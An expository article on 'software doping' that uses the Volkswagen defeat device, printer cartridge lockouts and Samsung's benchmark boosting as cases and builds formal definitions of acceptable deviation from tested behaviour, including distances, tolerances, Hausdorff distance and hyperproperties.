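# Specifying acceptable deviation from tested behaviour: distances, tolerances and exceptions

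## Products approved on a fixed set of test inputs

Regulators approve many products after testing them on a small set of standard inputs. A diesel car, for instance, has to follow one prescribed pattern of speeds in a laboratory while instruments measure its exhaust. Customers then use the product on untested inputs, and the approval is useful only if the product behaves there much as it did on the test. Since 2016 a group of computer scientists, most of them at Saarland University in Germany and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, has been working out how to specify exactly how close an untested input has to be to a tested one before the test result should carry over, and how far the behaviour may then drift. The Volkswagen emissions scandal prompted this work, and the group calls what Volkswagen did software doping.

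### The test cycle

An emissions test cycle lets different laboratories repeat the same measurement and compare cars. The car sits on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its driven wheels turn on rollers, and a driver follows a published curve of speed against time. Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) from 2000 until 2017.

The NEDC fixes nearly every condition of the test. Under Regulation No. 83 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the driver runs a 195-second urban pattern four times and then a 400-second extra-urban pattern, for a total of 1,180 seconds and about 11 kilometres. The top speed is 120 km/h, and DieselNet's *Emission Test Cycles* gives the average speed, including stops, as a little over 33 km/h. The test room must be between 20 and 30 °C. Before the test, the car stands at that temperature for at least six hours, until its oil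 and coolant are within two degrees of the room temperature. The daytime running lamps must be on. Because nobody can follow the speed curve perfectly, the regulation allows the driver to be off by 2 km/h in speed and by one second in time.

In the United States, too, a car manufacturer has to apply for a certificate before selling a model, and the application includes results from published Federal Test Procedures. Volkswagen accepted this description in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

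Publishing the test inputs lets an independent party check the result, but it also gives the manufacturer, second by second, the inputs that will decide the approval. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019) describes the tested behaviour as "only a trickle" of what the car can do on the road.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on its emissions tests. The cars' software, known in law as a defeat device, turned the full emission controls on only during a test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx). About 590,000 of the cars were in the United States. Volkswagen soon admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide had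 the software, Scientific American reported. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

Contag, Li and colleagues give the best technical account in *How They Did It* (2017). They took apart the firmware of the engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine. Bosch had built the unit and Volkswagen had configured it. The researchers got firmware from Volkswagen's repair portal and from car-tuning enthusiasts, who also trade Bosch's internal documentation.

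The engine's mode depended on one variable, innocuously named the "customer-specific acoustic condition" (the customer was Volkswagen). While it was on, the engine ran in its clean mode. In the version that Contag and colleagues describe most fully, it came on at engine start if coolant, fuel and oil were all between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level. Practically every trip therefore began in clean mode, and the rest of the logic served to switch the condition off.

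From 2007 on, the software did that mainly by comparing distance with time. The manufacturer could store pairs of curves in the controller, up to seven pairs in later versions. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance a car on a particular test cycle could have covered at each moment. Once the car's distance fell outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that cycle for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every cycle, the acoustic condition went off until the next engine start.

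*Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions* (Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues, 2018) discusses a 2013 Volkswagen Sharan in which one pair of curves closely encloses the NEDC. Driving the NEDC 5 km/h too slowly switches off the acoustic condition in under three minutes, when the car is less than 250 metres behind where it would be in the test.

A detector like this assumes the car is being tested until something rules that out, because mistaking a road trip for a test only makes the car run clean for a while, whereas mistaking a test for a road trip gets the manufacturer caught. Contag and colleagues describe a much cruder detector that General Motors used in its Cadillacs between 1991 and 1995. Emission tests were run with the air conditioning off, so the car treated running air conditioning as a sign that it was not being tested. General Motors paid an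 $11 million fine.

With the acoustic condition off, the controller changed how much fuel it injected and how much exhaust gas it fed back into the engine. Feeding exhaust back lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, instead of the required 120,000. The software reduced this wear by cleaning the exhaust less thoroughly outside emissions tests.

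Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for the curve-checking pattern and flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 firmware images. A few images from December 2014, when Californian regulators were already investigating, added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to turn on a dynamometer. The Fiat 500X used a simpler method, a timer. The NEDC lasts 1,180 seconds, and after 1,600 seconds of running, the car's controller purged the catalyst that traps NOx less often, which let more NOx through. A week before the accusations against the 500X, Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues wrote.

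Other companies' diesel cars also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Europe has since replaced the NEDC with a more varied laboratory procedure, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), and added tests on public roads.

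### Printers, phones and Error 53

Cars are one example, but the most common is probably the printer that refuses a technically compatible ink or toner cartridge from another manufacturer. Some printers only display a warning about the "foreign" cartridge, or report low toner well before the toner is low. Some laptops have refused to charge from another company's charger.

Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone is a case closer to the diesel engine, since it also behaved differently when tested. The hardware site AnandTech examined the phone in July 2013. Tyson (2013), in *Samsung's Galaxy S4 features a "BenchmarkBooster"*, summarises its finding that the graphics chip never ran above 480 MHz even in the most demanding games, but reached 533 MHz when certain popular benchmark programs started. Buyers use scores from those programs to compare phones.

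Samsung did not dispute the clock speeds, only the reason for them. Its explanation, quoted by Shimpi and Klug (2013) in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, was that 533 MHz was the normal maximum and that the phone lowered it to 480 MHz for certain games that might overload the chip in prolonged use. According to Samsung, the phone treated benchmarks like other full-screen apps. That is a possible engineering decision, but it is hard to reconcile with code called "BenchmarkBooster". Engadget (2013) noted in *Samsung caught boosting benchmark performance numbers on Exynos devices* that Samsung's first response did not explain the code.

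In early 2016, a glitch in an Apple software update made iPhone 6 phones unusable if an unauthorised repairer had worked on them. The fault, known as "Error 53", looked like punishment for going elsewhere for repairs, but it was not deliberate, and Apple apologised and fixed it.

### What counts as doping

In *Facets of Software Doping*, a short paper from 2016, Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues tried to say what such cases have in common. Software is doped, on their first and informal definition, if the manufacturer has included hidden functionality whose effect is intentionally to favour some party against the interest of society or of the software's licensee, usually the person who bought the device. The mention of society matters, because the owner may be perfectly happy with the result. They give the example of "chip-tuning", in which an owner has a vehicle's control software rewritten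 to get more power or to get round a legal speed limit. (It fits the definition loosely, since there the owner rather than the manufacturer wants the change.)

The word "hidden" is a weak spot in this wording, because many of the carmakers that failed the European road tests had not concealed their defeat devices. They claimed that the devices fell under an exemption. But Barthe and colleagues first gave up the word "intentionally", because of Error 53. If Apple's designers had meant to punish customers for using other repairers, the same update would have been a clear case of doping, and nobody holding the phone could have told the difference. Barthe and colleagues therefore defined doping by behaviour alone. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) did the same in *Is your software on dope?*, which expressed the informal ideas mathematically.

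A drawback of this decision is that a programming slip that makes emissions jump just outside the test now counts as doping, even though nobody planned it. Other faults go undetected. Hermanns and colleagues mention that BMW attributed excess emissions in some of its cars to a software bug that raised them both on the road and on the dynamometer. If both rise by the same amount, comparing them does not reveal the fault, which can be caught only by checking the car against the ordinary legal limit. The decision still seems right, because an outsider can measure exhaust, whereas it took prosecutors to establish what engineers intended in the Volkswagen case.

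The formal definition of doping blurs the line between doping and an ordinary bug. Biewer and colleagues distinguish the two by what the people involved want. A bug is usually a small coding error that the manufacturer also wants removed. With doping, the manufacturer and the other party disagree about what the software should do, so the manufacturer has no reason to remove it, and the other party has to find it in the finished product, usually without seeing the code. Doping can also take up a considerable part of a program. In Bosch's documentation for Volkswagen's controllers, the acoustic condition affected one or two subsystems in 2005 and as many as ten in 2009, which is unlikely to be the result of a small coding error. Testers can't see these differences from behaviour alone. If they find doped behaviour in the formal sense, they have grounds to question the manufacturer, but the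 cause may be an honest mistake.

A security backdoor is a deliberate weakness that lets someone who knows about it get past a protection. D'Argenio and colleagues cite as the prominent example a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST had adopted. Security researchers had studied this kind of sabotage before 2016. A search for backdoors would miss a printer that rejects a rival's cartridge or a diesel engine that pollutes heavily on the motorway, because neither lets in an intruder or leaks secrets.

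### Distance, tolerance and contract

To judge a program's behaviour, we treat the program as a function from inputs to outputs. The printer takes a document and the details of its cartridge as input, and it outputs pages or a warning light. The other running example is a toy emission controller. It reads the throttle position and calculates how much urea solution to inject into the exhaust, where the urea breaks down NOx. Its visible output is the NOx that leaves the tailpipe. The urea dose is internal, so a regulator has to measure the NOx, not just the dose.

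Standard inputs are those on which an authority officially tests the product, or on which maker and user have agreed how it should behave. For the car, they are the test cycle. Requiring correct behaviour only on the standard inputs works tolerably for the printer, where one can require every compatible cartridge to print the same pages. It fails completely for the car, because Volkswagen's cars did behave correctly on the test.

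So the requirement has to extend beyond the test, and Barthe and colleagues extended it by what they called a "reasonable distance". A distance is a rule that gives a number for how far apart two inputs or two outputs are. It might be the difference in speed, in km/h, between two drives, or the difference in NOx between two exhaust measurements. Each distance comes with a tolerance. The input tolerance is how far an input may lie from a standard input and still be covered by the requirement, and the output tolerance is how far the resulting output may lie from the one on the test. Software is called clean if it meets this requirement and doped if it does not.

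Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car emits 70 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the test cycle, and that the tolerances are 10 km/h for the input and 40 milligrams per kilometre for the output. Any drive that stays within 10 km/h of the cycle may then produce at most 110 milligrams per kilometre. The drive that exposed the Sharan was only 5 km/h below the NEDC, so a large jump in NOx there would break the promise. The promise does not cover a drive at 160 km/h, which is outside the input tolerance. Barthe and colleagues wanted a limit of this kind because other requirements, especially safety, may rightly change what the software does far from the test.

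The input tolerance has to be larger than the 2 km/h by which the NEDC lets drivers deviate from the prescribed speed. The NEDC allows that deviation because a human drives the test. The EU acknowledged in 2018 that "some margin of tolerance is necessary" in the WLTP, but warned manufacturers not to exploit it. An input tolerance no larger than this margin would cover little except imperfect runs of the test itself. Biewer and colleagues picture the input tolerance as a tube around the standard input, with a second tube around the standard output. As long as the drive stays in the first tube, the exhaust emissions have to stay in the second. Volkswagen's engineers had also drawn a tube around the NEDC, which they used to decide when the car could stop limiting its emissions.

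The contract consists of the standard inputs, the distances and the tolerances, which someone must choose because the mathematics does not determine them. Biewer and colleagues imagine that manufacturers might publish the tolerances for each model, so that buyers could compare cars by how far their clean behaviour extends, or that the authorities might write them into emissions law. It matters who chooses, because Volkswagen's software counts as clean under a contract with an input tolerance of zero.

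## From identical behaviour on the test to bounded deviation near it

D'Argenio and colleagues began with the printer, where it is almost enough to demand identical output, and introduced distances and tolerances later. They changed their definition each time they found a program that it classified wrongly. The programs run once and stop. Each has a parameter, which stays fixed while it runs, and an input, which it works on. The printer's parameter is the information on its cartridge, and its input is a document. For a program S with parameter p and input i, S(p)(i) is the output, meaning whatever a user can see.

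### Equal output for every compatible cartridge

The plain printer looks up the type of the cartridge. If the type is compatible, it reads the document and prints it; otherwise it turns on the alert lamp. A manufacturer that wants to sell more of its own cartridges needs to change only one line. The doped printer looks up the brand instead of the type, and turns on the lamp for every brand except the manufacturer's.

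Nobody expects a printer to work with a cartridge that doesn't fit, so the comparison has to leave such cartridges out. D'Argenio and colleagues do this with a set of parameters of interest, PIntrs, which for the printer contains the compatible cartridges of every brand. Their first attempt at a definition is that a program is clean if, for any two parameters of interest p and p′ and for every input i,

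S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i).

The plain printer passes. The doped printer fails when someone sends it the same letter twice, once with the manufacturer's cartridge and once with a compatible one from a rival, because it prints the letter only with the manufacturer's cartridge. The lamp is part of the output, so a printer that prints the letter both times but lights the lamp to warn about the rival's cartridge also fails.

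This definition only compares outputs and does not specify what they should be, so a printer that turned on the lamp for every cartridge ever made would be clean. The choice of PIntrs matters more, because a manufacturer who could define "compatible" as "made by us" would make the doped printer clean without changing its software.

### A new file format

Suppose the manufacturer invents a more efficient file format that needs new technology in the cartridge. D'Argenio and colleagues compare this to the arrival of PostScript, a language for describing whole pages, at a time when printers handled dots or plain text. The extended printer still prints every ordinary document with any compatible cartridge. It prints a document in the new format only if the cartridge supports that format, and otherwise turns on the lamp.

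A document in the new format prints with the manufacturer's cartridge but turns on the lamp with a rival's compatible one. If outputs have to be equal for every input, the extended printer is therefore doped, even though no customer has lost anything. Under such a rule, a manufacturer could never add a feature that needs new hardware.

The remedy is to compare behaviour only on standard inputs, which for the printer are documents in the ordinary formats. Under the paper's Definition 1, a program is clean if S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i) for any two parameters of interest p and p′ and every i in StdIn, the set of standard inputs. The extended printer now passes, but the doped printer still fails because it won't print even an ordinary letter with a rival's cartridge.

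Anything a program does on inputs outside StdIn now counts as correct. If most documents later moved to the new format, the extended printer would lock its owners into one brand and still count as clean until somebody added the format to the standard inputs.

In their 2019 paper on doping tests, Biewer and colleagues write the same definition without parameters. They treat the cartridge as part of the input and say which inputs are equivalent. Two inputs to the printer are equivalent if they contain the same documents, whatever the cartridge's brand and toner level, provided there is enough toner. A program is clean if equivalent standard inputs always lead to the same output. This mostly changes the notation, but including the toner level is useful because a printer that reports low toner when the cartridge is half full now counts as doped.

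### A doped controller that passes

The toy emission controller sets the dose of urea solution for each throttle position x, and the NOx at the tailpipe is then

NOx = x³ / (2 · dose).

D'Argenio and colleagues made up this formula, which only has to make NOx rise with the throttle and fall with the dose. The throttle can take any value above 0 and up to 2, written (0, 2], and the official test covers (0, 1].

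The clean controller injects x², so it emits x³/(2x²), which is x/2. The doped controller does the same while the throttle is in the test range. Above 1 it injects only x, so it emits x²/2. At full throttle the clean controller injects 4 units of urea and emits 1 unit of NOx, while the doped one injects 2 units and emits 2.

The doped controller is clean under Definition 1. The controller has no parameters, so the two sides of the equation are the same program at the same throttle position, and the definition requires only that S(x) = S(x), which holds for every emission controller. Adding a parameter, such as the brand of urea solution, would not help much, because the definition would still cover only throttle positions up to 1, where the doped controller works properly.

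To catch the doped controller, a definition has to compare an input inside the test with one outside.

### Robustly clean programs

Definition 2 does this with the distances and tolerances of the contract. Let d_In be the distance on inputs and d_Out the distance on outputs. D'Argenio and colleagues require only that a distance is the same in both directions and that it is zero between a thing and itself. A program is robustly clean if, for any two parameters of interest p and p′, any standard input i and any input i′ whatsoever,

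if d_In(i, i′) ≤ κ_i, then d_Out(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ κ_o.

This form is for programs that always finish and have exactly one output for each input.

Definition 2 does not compare two untested inputs directly. If both are within κ_i of the same standard input, each output must be within κ_o of the standard output, but with an ordinary distance, such as the difference in NOx, the two outputs may be up to 2κ_o apart. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) gives a version without standard inputs, in which any two inputs within κ_i of each other must have outputs within κ_o. This version requires much more because it applies to neighbouring inputs even far from the test, whereas Definition 2 applies only within κ_i of a standard input.

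For the toy controller, D'Argenio and colleagues measure distance as the absolute difference, |x − x′|, for both throttle and NOx. They set the input tolerance κ_i to 2 and the output tolerance κ_o to 1. Any two throttle positions in (0, 2] are less than 2 apart, so the input tolerance covers every position.

The clean controller passes, since its outputs for x and x′ differ by |x − x′|/2, which is always less than 1. The doped controller emits 0.5 at a throttle of 1, which is a standard input, and 2 at a throttle of 2. The difference is 1.5, so it fails.

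With a smaller input tolerance, the doped controller may pass. Take the highest standard input, x = 1, and open the throttle further by h. The doped controller then emits

(1 + h)²/2 = 0.5 + h + h²/2,

which is h + h²/2 more than at x = 1. This exceeds κ_o = 1 only if h is greater than √3 − 1, or about 0.73. No lower standard input exposes the doping at a shorter distance. So if the contract keeps κ_o at 1 but sets κ_i at 0.7, the doped controller is robustly clean. At a throttle of 1.7 it emits 1.445, while the clean controller emits 0.85, so it can put out 70 per cent more NOx than it should without breaking its contract.

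The problem here is the output tolerance of 1, which is very large for a controller that emits at most 0.5 anywhere on the test. With κ_i = 0.7, the clean controller needs an output tolerance of 0.35 and the doped one needs 0.945, so any κ_o from 0.35 up to just under 0.945 separates them. More generally, for an input tolerance of up to 1, the clean controller needs κ_i/2 and the doped one needs κ_i + κ_i²/2. This range is easy to find when both formulas are known, but a regulator who has only the finished car would have to estimate how a clean one behaves.

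The output tolerance can also be too small. Definition 2 compares i′ with every standard input within κ_i, and i′ may itself be a standard input, so the tolerance must allow for the normal variation in output within the test. The clean controller emits 0.05 at a throttle of 0.1 and 0.5 at a throttle of 1. Under a contract with κ_i = 2 and κ_o = 0.4, it would count as doped because these outputs differ by 0.45, even though both throttle positions are on the test and nobody disputes its behaviour at either.

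In the printer example, Definition 2 changes the cartridge and the document at once, so a document in the new format might count as an untested input close to an ordinary one. If it did, the extended printer would fail, because turning on the lamp is nothing like printing the page. To avoid this, the contract has to place the new format more than κ_i away from every ordinary document.

### A limit that grows with the distance

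Even well-chosen tolerances have a weakness, because the whole output tolerance becomes available as soon as the input leaves the test. A third controller could behave like the clean one up to a throttle of 1 and emit an extra 0.25 above that. With κ_i and κ_o both at 0.5, it is robustly clean, because the throttle changes its output by at most 0.25 and the extra emissions add another 0.25, which together equal the 0.5 allowed. Yet its emissions rise by half, from 0.5 to 0.75, as soon as the throttle passes 1.

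D'Argenio and colleagues therefore replace the two tolerances with a function f that sets a limit for each distance. In Definition 4, a program is f-clean if, for any two parameters of interest p and p′, any standard input i and any input i′,

d_Out(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′)).

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) calls this func-clean. It also gives a shorter form without parameters, which is enough for the toy controller.

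For the controller, D'Argenio and colleagues choose f(d) = d/2, so NOx emissions may change by at most half as much as the throttle. The table compares several throttle positions with the standard input x = 1, where both controllers emit 0.5.

| Throttle | NOx, clean | NOx, doped | Change from x = 1, clean | Change from x = 1, doped | Limit f(d) = d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
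| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 1.7 | 0.85 | 1.445 | 0.35 | 0.945 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The clean controller stays within the limit everywhere. The doped one exceeds it at every throttle position 1 + h with h > 0, because h + h²/2 is greater than h/2. D'Argenio and colleagues use positions 1 and 1.5 as their counterexample, but any position above 1 would work in place of 1.5. The third controller also fails, because its jump of 0.25 just above the test range is far more than f permits at such a short distance.

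A tester who looked only for a sudden jump would miss the doped controller. At a throttle of 1 both controllers emit the same amount, and the doped one then drifts away smoothly. Biewer and colleagues make a similar complaint about the law, which prohibits mechanisms that simply turn the exhaust cleaning off. A manufacturer can get round such a ban by reducing the cleaning gradually, even if the overall effect is drastic. (Whether the output should change continuously is a separate question, and f-clean does not require it.)

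The function f may also be infinite at some distances, which means the contract sets no limit there. The function d/2 is always finite, so the contract limits deviation on every possible input. That is harmless in the toy example, where the throttle ends at 2, but a contract for a real car would need a distance beyond which it no longer applies.

The choice of f has to be rather exact. In the table, the clean controller deviates by as much as f allows at every throttle position. A controller that emitted 0.505x instead of x/2, one per cent more, would count as doped under the same f. A real engine never emits exactly the same amount twice, so a usable f also has to permit some difference at a distance of zero. To catch doping right at the edge of the test, whoever writes the contract has to know fairly well how quickly a clean car's emissions rise.

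### Programs with several possible outputs

A real car at a given throttle position may emit slightly more or less NOx, depending on chemistry and on conditions that no sensor measures. Biewer and colleagues recommend modelling such unknown influences as nondeterminism, so the program has a set of possible outputs for each input. S(p)(i) is then a set, so the definitions need a distance between sets.

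D'Argenio and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. Given two sets of outputs A and B, take each output in A, find the closest output in B and note how far away it is. Keep the largest of these numbers. Then do the same starting from B, and take the larger of the two results. In symbols,

H(d)(A, B) = max { sup over a in A of inf over b in B of d(a, b), sup over b in B of inf over a in A of d(a, b) }.

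For finite sets, "sup" and "inf" are simply the largest and the smallest value.

Suppose a car emits either 0.5 or 0.6 at a standard throttle position, and 0.5, 0.6 or 2 at a nearby position. Both standard outputs have an exact match among the nearby outputs, so a comparison in that direction alone gives a distance of 0 and misses the output 2. In the other direction, the closest standard output to 2 is 0.6. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1.4, and with κ_o = 1 the car is doped.

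The direction that is useless for this car can be important in other cases. Suppose a phone's graphics chip may run at 480 or 533 MHz in a benchmark program but only at 480 MHz in a game. The game adds no new speeds, since 480 MHz also occurs in the benchmark. But 533 MHz is missing from the game, and the closest speed there is 53 MHz away.

For robustly clean programs with several outputs, Definition 2 requires H(d_Out)(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ κ_o whenever i′ is within κ_i of the standard input i. This means that every output the program can produce for i must be within κ_o of some output for i′, and every output for i′ must be within κ_o of some output for i. These conditions match the formula exactly when each output has a closest counterpart, as it does in finite sets. Definition 4 changes in the same way, with f(d_In(i, i′)) in place of κ_o.

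Biewer, Baum and colleagues say that the first condition forbids losing behaviour that the standard input allows, and the second forbids introducing new behaviour. They call the conditions l-robust and u-robust cleanness, for lower and upper bound. If the program has only one output for each input, the two conditions are the same.

The full definition is stricter than necessary for emissions. A car that could emit 0.5 or 2 on the test but only 0.5 on the road would count as doped because it had lost a behaviour, even though it would be cleaner on the road. Dropping the first condition only partly solves this. Distance is symmetric, so a car with a single output that is far lower on the road than on the test would still break the limit.

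The Hausdorff distance also ignores how often each output occurs. A car that emits 2 units on one trip in a thousand is as far from the standard as one that does so on every second trip. D'Argenio and colleagues mention probabilities as a possible extension of their definitions.

### How each definition contains the one before

Each definition is a special case of the next. If StdIn contains every possible input, Definition 1 becomes the first attempt, which requires equal outputs for all documents.

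Definition 2 reduces to Definition 1 if any two different inputs are more than κ_i apart and any two different outputs are more than κ_o apart. The only input within κ_i of a standard input is then that input itself, and the only output within κ_o of the standard output is an identical one. Definition 2 then requires only that each standard input give the same output for every parameter of interest.

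Definition 2 is the special case of Definition 4 in which f(d) = κ_o for every distance d up to κ_i and f(d) = ∞ beyond that. The limit is then constant within the input tolerance, and there is no limit outside it.

Whether an f-clean program is also robustly clean, and whether a robustly clean one satisfies Definition 1, depends on the contract. A printer that prints slightly paler pages with a rival's cartridge may be robustly clean under a contract that tolerates small differences in shade, but it is doped under Definition 1, which tolerates none. At the end of their paper, D'Argenio and colleagues recover the exact requirement in a more general definition that combines equality on the standard inputs with a limit f near them.

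The containment is useful because a method that handles f-clean programs can also handle all the others. Different products can also share one framework and differ only in their contracts. Biewer's dissertation, *Software doping* (2023), applies such definitions to software "from printers to cars to discriminatory AI systems".

### Why one run is not enough

An inspector needs one measurement to check a car against a fixed legal emissions limit, because a car that emits too much on a single run has broken the limit, whatever it does on other runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of requirement a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Formally, a trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. One of their examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has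 read from a file.

Nobody can judge in this way whether a controller is clean. The doped controller emits 2 units at full throttle. A much dirtier engine that emits 2 units at every throttle position does exactly the same at full throttle, and it is robustly clean, since its output never changes. (It would fail the official test, but for a different reason.)

The same argument works for all the other runs of the doped controller. Up to a throttle of 1, they are also runs of the clean controller. Above 1, a run at throttle x with an output of x²/2 is also a run of an engine that always emits that amount. So every run of the doped controller is a run of some clean program, and a list of permitted runs that accepted all the clean programs would also accept the doped controller.

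Clarkson and Schneider therefore defined a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. It specifies which systems are acceptable, each represented by all of its runs, rather than which runs are acceptable. In their example, requiring the mean response time within each run to stay below one second is a trace property, but requiring the mean over all runs to stay below one second is not, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

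They had security in mind, where such requirements were already familiar. Noninterference, which dates from 1982, requires that the actions of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also describes observational determinism, under which any two runs with the same public input must look the same to an observer without clearance. Finkbeiner also co-wrote the doping definitions, and Definition 1 for the printer is almost the same requirement, with the cartridge brand as the secret. Somebody who sees only the document, the pages and the lamp should not be able to tell which compatible brand is inside.

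Robustly clean programs have to keep the outputs for similar inputs close together. This resembles another of Finkbeiner's examples, the engineering notion of robustness, which means that a system stays close to its expected course when something disturbs it. Other hyperproperties use distances to keep outputs apart. For example, a code for sending data over a noisy line has to turn different messages into signals that differ in at least a certain number of places, so that the receiver can still tell them apart after a few errors.

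Engineers often start with a loose description of a system and later settle the choices it left open, which computer scientists call refinement. Clarkson and Schneider point out that refinement never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. In their example, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. If an engineer then makes the system always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret.

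The same can happen with emissions if a loose design permits any NOx value in (0, 2] at every throttle position. The set of possible outputs is the same everywhere, so the Hausdorff distance between the sets at any two positions is zero and the design is clean under any tolerances. But the doped controller implements this design, since all its outputs lie in that range. A regulator who approved the design and left the remaining choices to the manufacturer would therefore not have ruled out the doped controller.

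If a program has only one possible output for each input, two runs, one on a standard input and one on a nearby input, are enough to show that it is doped. This is harder when an input has several possible outputs. To show that a car has lost some behaviour, an inspector would have to know that a matching output can never occur, and Biewer and colleagues observe that failing to see one in a finite number of attempts does not prove this.

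A monitor, a program that checks a system while it operates, also has to keep records. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) notes that the monitor's history can grow because a run continues or because a new run begins. For some hyperproperties, no finite history is enough to reach a verdict.

### The manufacturer's own specification

A product can also be compared with a written specification of what a clean program should do, which may seem simpler than comparing instances of the program with each other. Barthe and colleagues found this reasonable in 2016, but thought that comparing instances was more general. D'Argenio and colleagues connect the two approaches by treating the specification as one more instance of the program, with a special parameter p̂, so that S(p̂) is the specified behaviour. If all instances have to agree with each other, they also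 have to agree with S(p̂).

For Definition 1 the two approaches are equivalent, because two outputs that both equal the specified output also equal each other. With tolerances, the approaches are no longer quite equivalent. One cartridge might produce a page darker than the specified page by κ_o, and another a page lighter by κ_o. Each page would be within tolerance of the specification, but the two would differ from each other by 2κ_o.

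The main difficulty is that the manufacturer writes the specification and often keeps it secret. Even obtaining it may not help. Bosch's documentation for Volkswagen's engine controllers included the acoustic condition, so comparing a car's behaviour with that document would not have revealed a discrepancy when the car turned down its emission controls on the road.

Under the definitions of D'Argenio and colleagues, an outsider does not need the manufacturer's specification. Biewer and colleagues state that the specification is missing in their setting, and they construct one from the standard inputs, the outputs observed for them, and the distances and tolerances in the contract. The product's behaviour on the test becomes the reference for its behaviour elsewhere. The manufacturer has little ground to object to this reference because it used the same behaviour to get the product approved.

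It also means that different cars face different limits. With κ_o = 1, a car that emits 0.2 on the test may emit up to 1.2 nearby, and a car that emits 0.5 may emit up to 1.5. A manufacturer that builds a car with lower test emissions therefore has to meet a stricter limit on the road. A legislator could avoid this by setting one fixed limit for driving outside the test, which an inspector could check from a single run. This is feasible for NOx because the law already sets a numerical limit. For a printer, it would require specifying what every page should look like, and comparing the pages from two cartridges is much easier.

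## Systems that run over time

The toy controller reads one throttle position, sets one dose of urea and stops. A real controller runs for as long as the engine does, and its dose depends partly on what it measured earlier. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore describe such a program as a function on infinite sequences that produces a k-th output for each k-th input. A standard input is then also a sequence, such as the second-by-second speeds that the NEDC prescribes.

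Definition 1 applies unchanged to systems that run over time. For any standard sequence, the outputs must still be identical for all parameters of interest. Problems arise when the definition allows for distances and tolerances.

### A late excuse for an early difference

The simplest approach keeps Definition 2 and measures one distance between whole drives, such as the largest difference in speed at any moment. Suppose the input tolerance κ_i is 15 km/h. A driver stays 5 km/h below the cycle for 17 minutes and then goes 30 km/h above it. In minute 3, the car emits five times as much NOx as it did on the cycle. The distance between the two drives is 30 km/h, so Definition 2 sets no limit for any part of this drive, including minute 3, when the driver was still within the tolerance.

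The controller's behaviour in minute 3 cannot depend on what happens in minute 17, so it would produce the same excess on a drive that stayed near the cycle to the end. That drive would show that the car is non-compliant. A tester who has only the first recording would still have to discard it, although it contains enough evidence to show the same thing.

### Comparing drives up to each moment

D'Argenio and colleagues solve this by measuring distances between prefixes. The prefix i[..k] is the input sequence i up to its k-th entry, and S(p)(i)[..k] is the set of output sequences that the program can produce for i, each cut off at the same point. Under Definition 7, a program is robustly clean if, for any two parameters of interest p and p′, any standard input i, any input i′ and every k,

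if d_In(i[..j], i′[..j]) ≤ κ_i for all j ≤ k, then H(d_Out)(S(p)(i)[..k], S(p′)(i′)[..k]) ≤ κ_o.

As long as the drive has stayed within the input tolerance up to now, the output up to now must be within the output tolerance. In the example, this condition already fails in minute 3.

Definition 9 does the same for f-clean programs. For the same p, p′, i and i′, and again for every k,

H(d_Out)(S(p)(i)[..k], S(p′)(i′)[..k]) ≤ f(d_In(i[..k], i′[..k])).

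Once a pair of drives has broken either condition, nothing later can undo the violation. The condition for minute 3 depends only on inputs and outputs up to minute 3, which no longer change. Computer scientists call this kind of condition a safety property (the term has nothing to do with accidents) and the part of the drives up to the violation a bad prefix.

This can be stricter than a regulator wants. Suppose the output is the total NOx emitted so far and κ_o is 500 milligrams. A car that is 600 milligrams above the standard run after five minutes is doped, even if it then runs so cleanly that it finishes only 200 milligrams above. If only the final total matters, the contract has to compare only the final outputs.

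When a program has several possible outputs, a definition must also settle whether the matching output may change during the drive. Suppose that on the cycle a car emits either 1 milligram of NOx per second throughout or 2 milligrams throughout. On a nearby drive, it starts at either value and switches to the other halfway. If the output distance compares only current values, the two drives do not differ under Definition 7, because 1 and 2 are possible at every moment on both. In their 2023 paper on human oversight, Biewer and colleagues require a single standard run that matches from beginning to end. No standard run contains a switch, so under their version the car is doped for any κ_o below 1.

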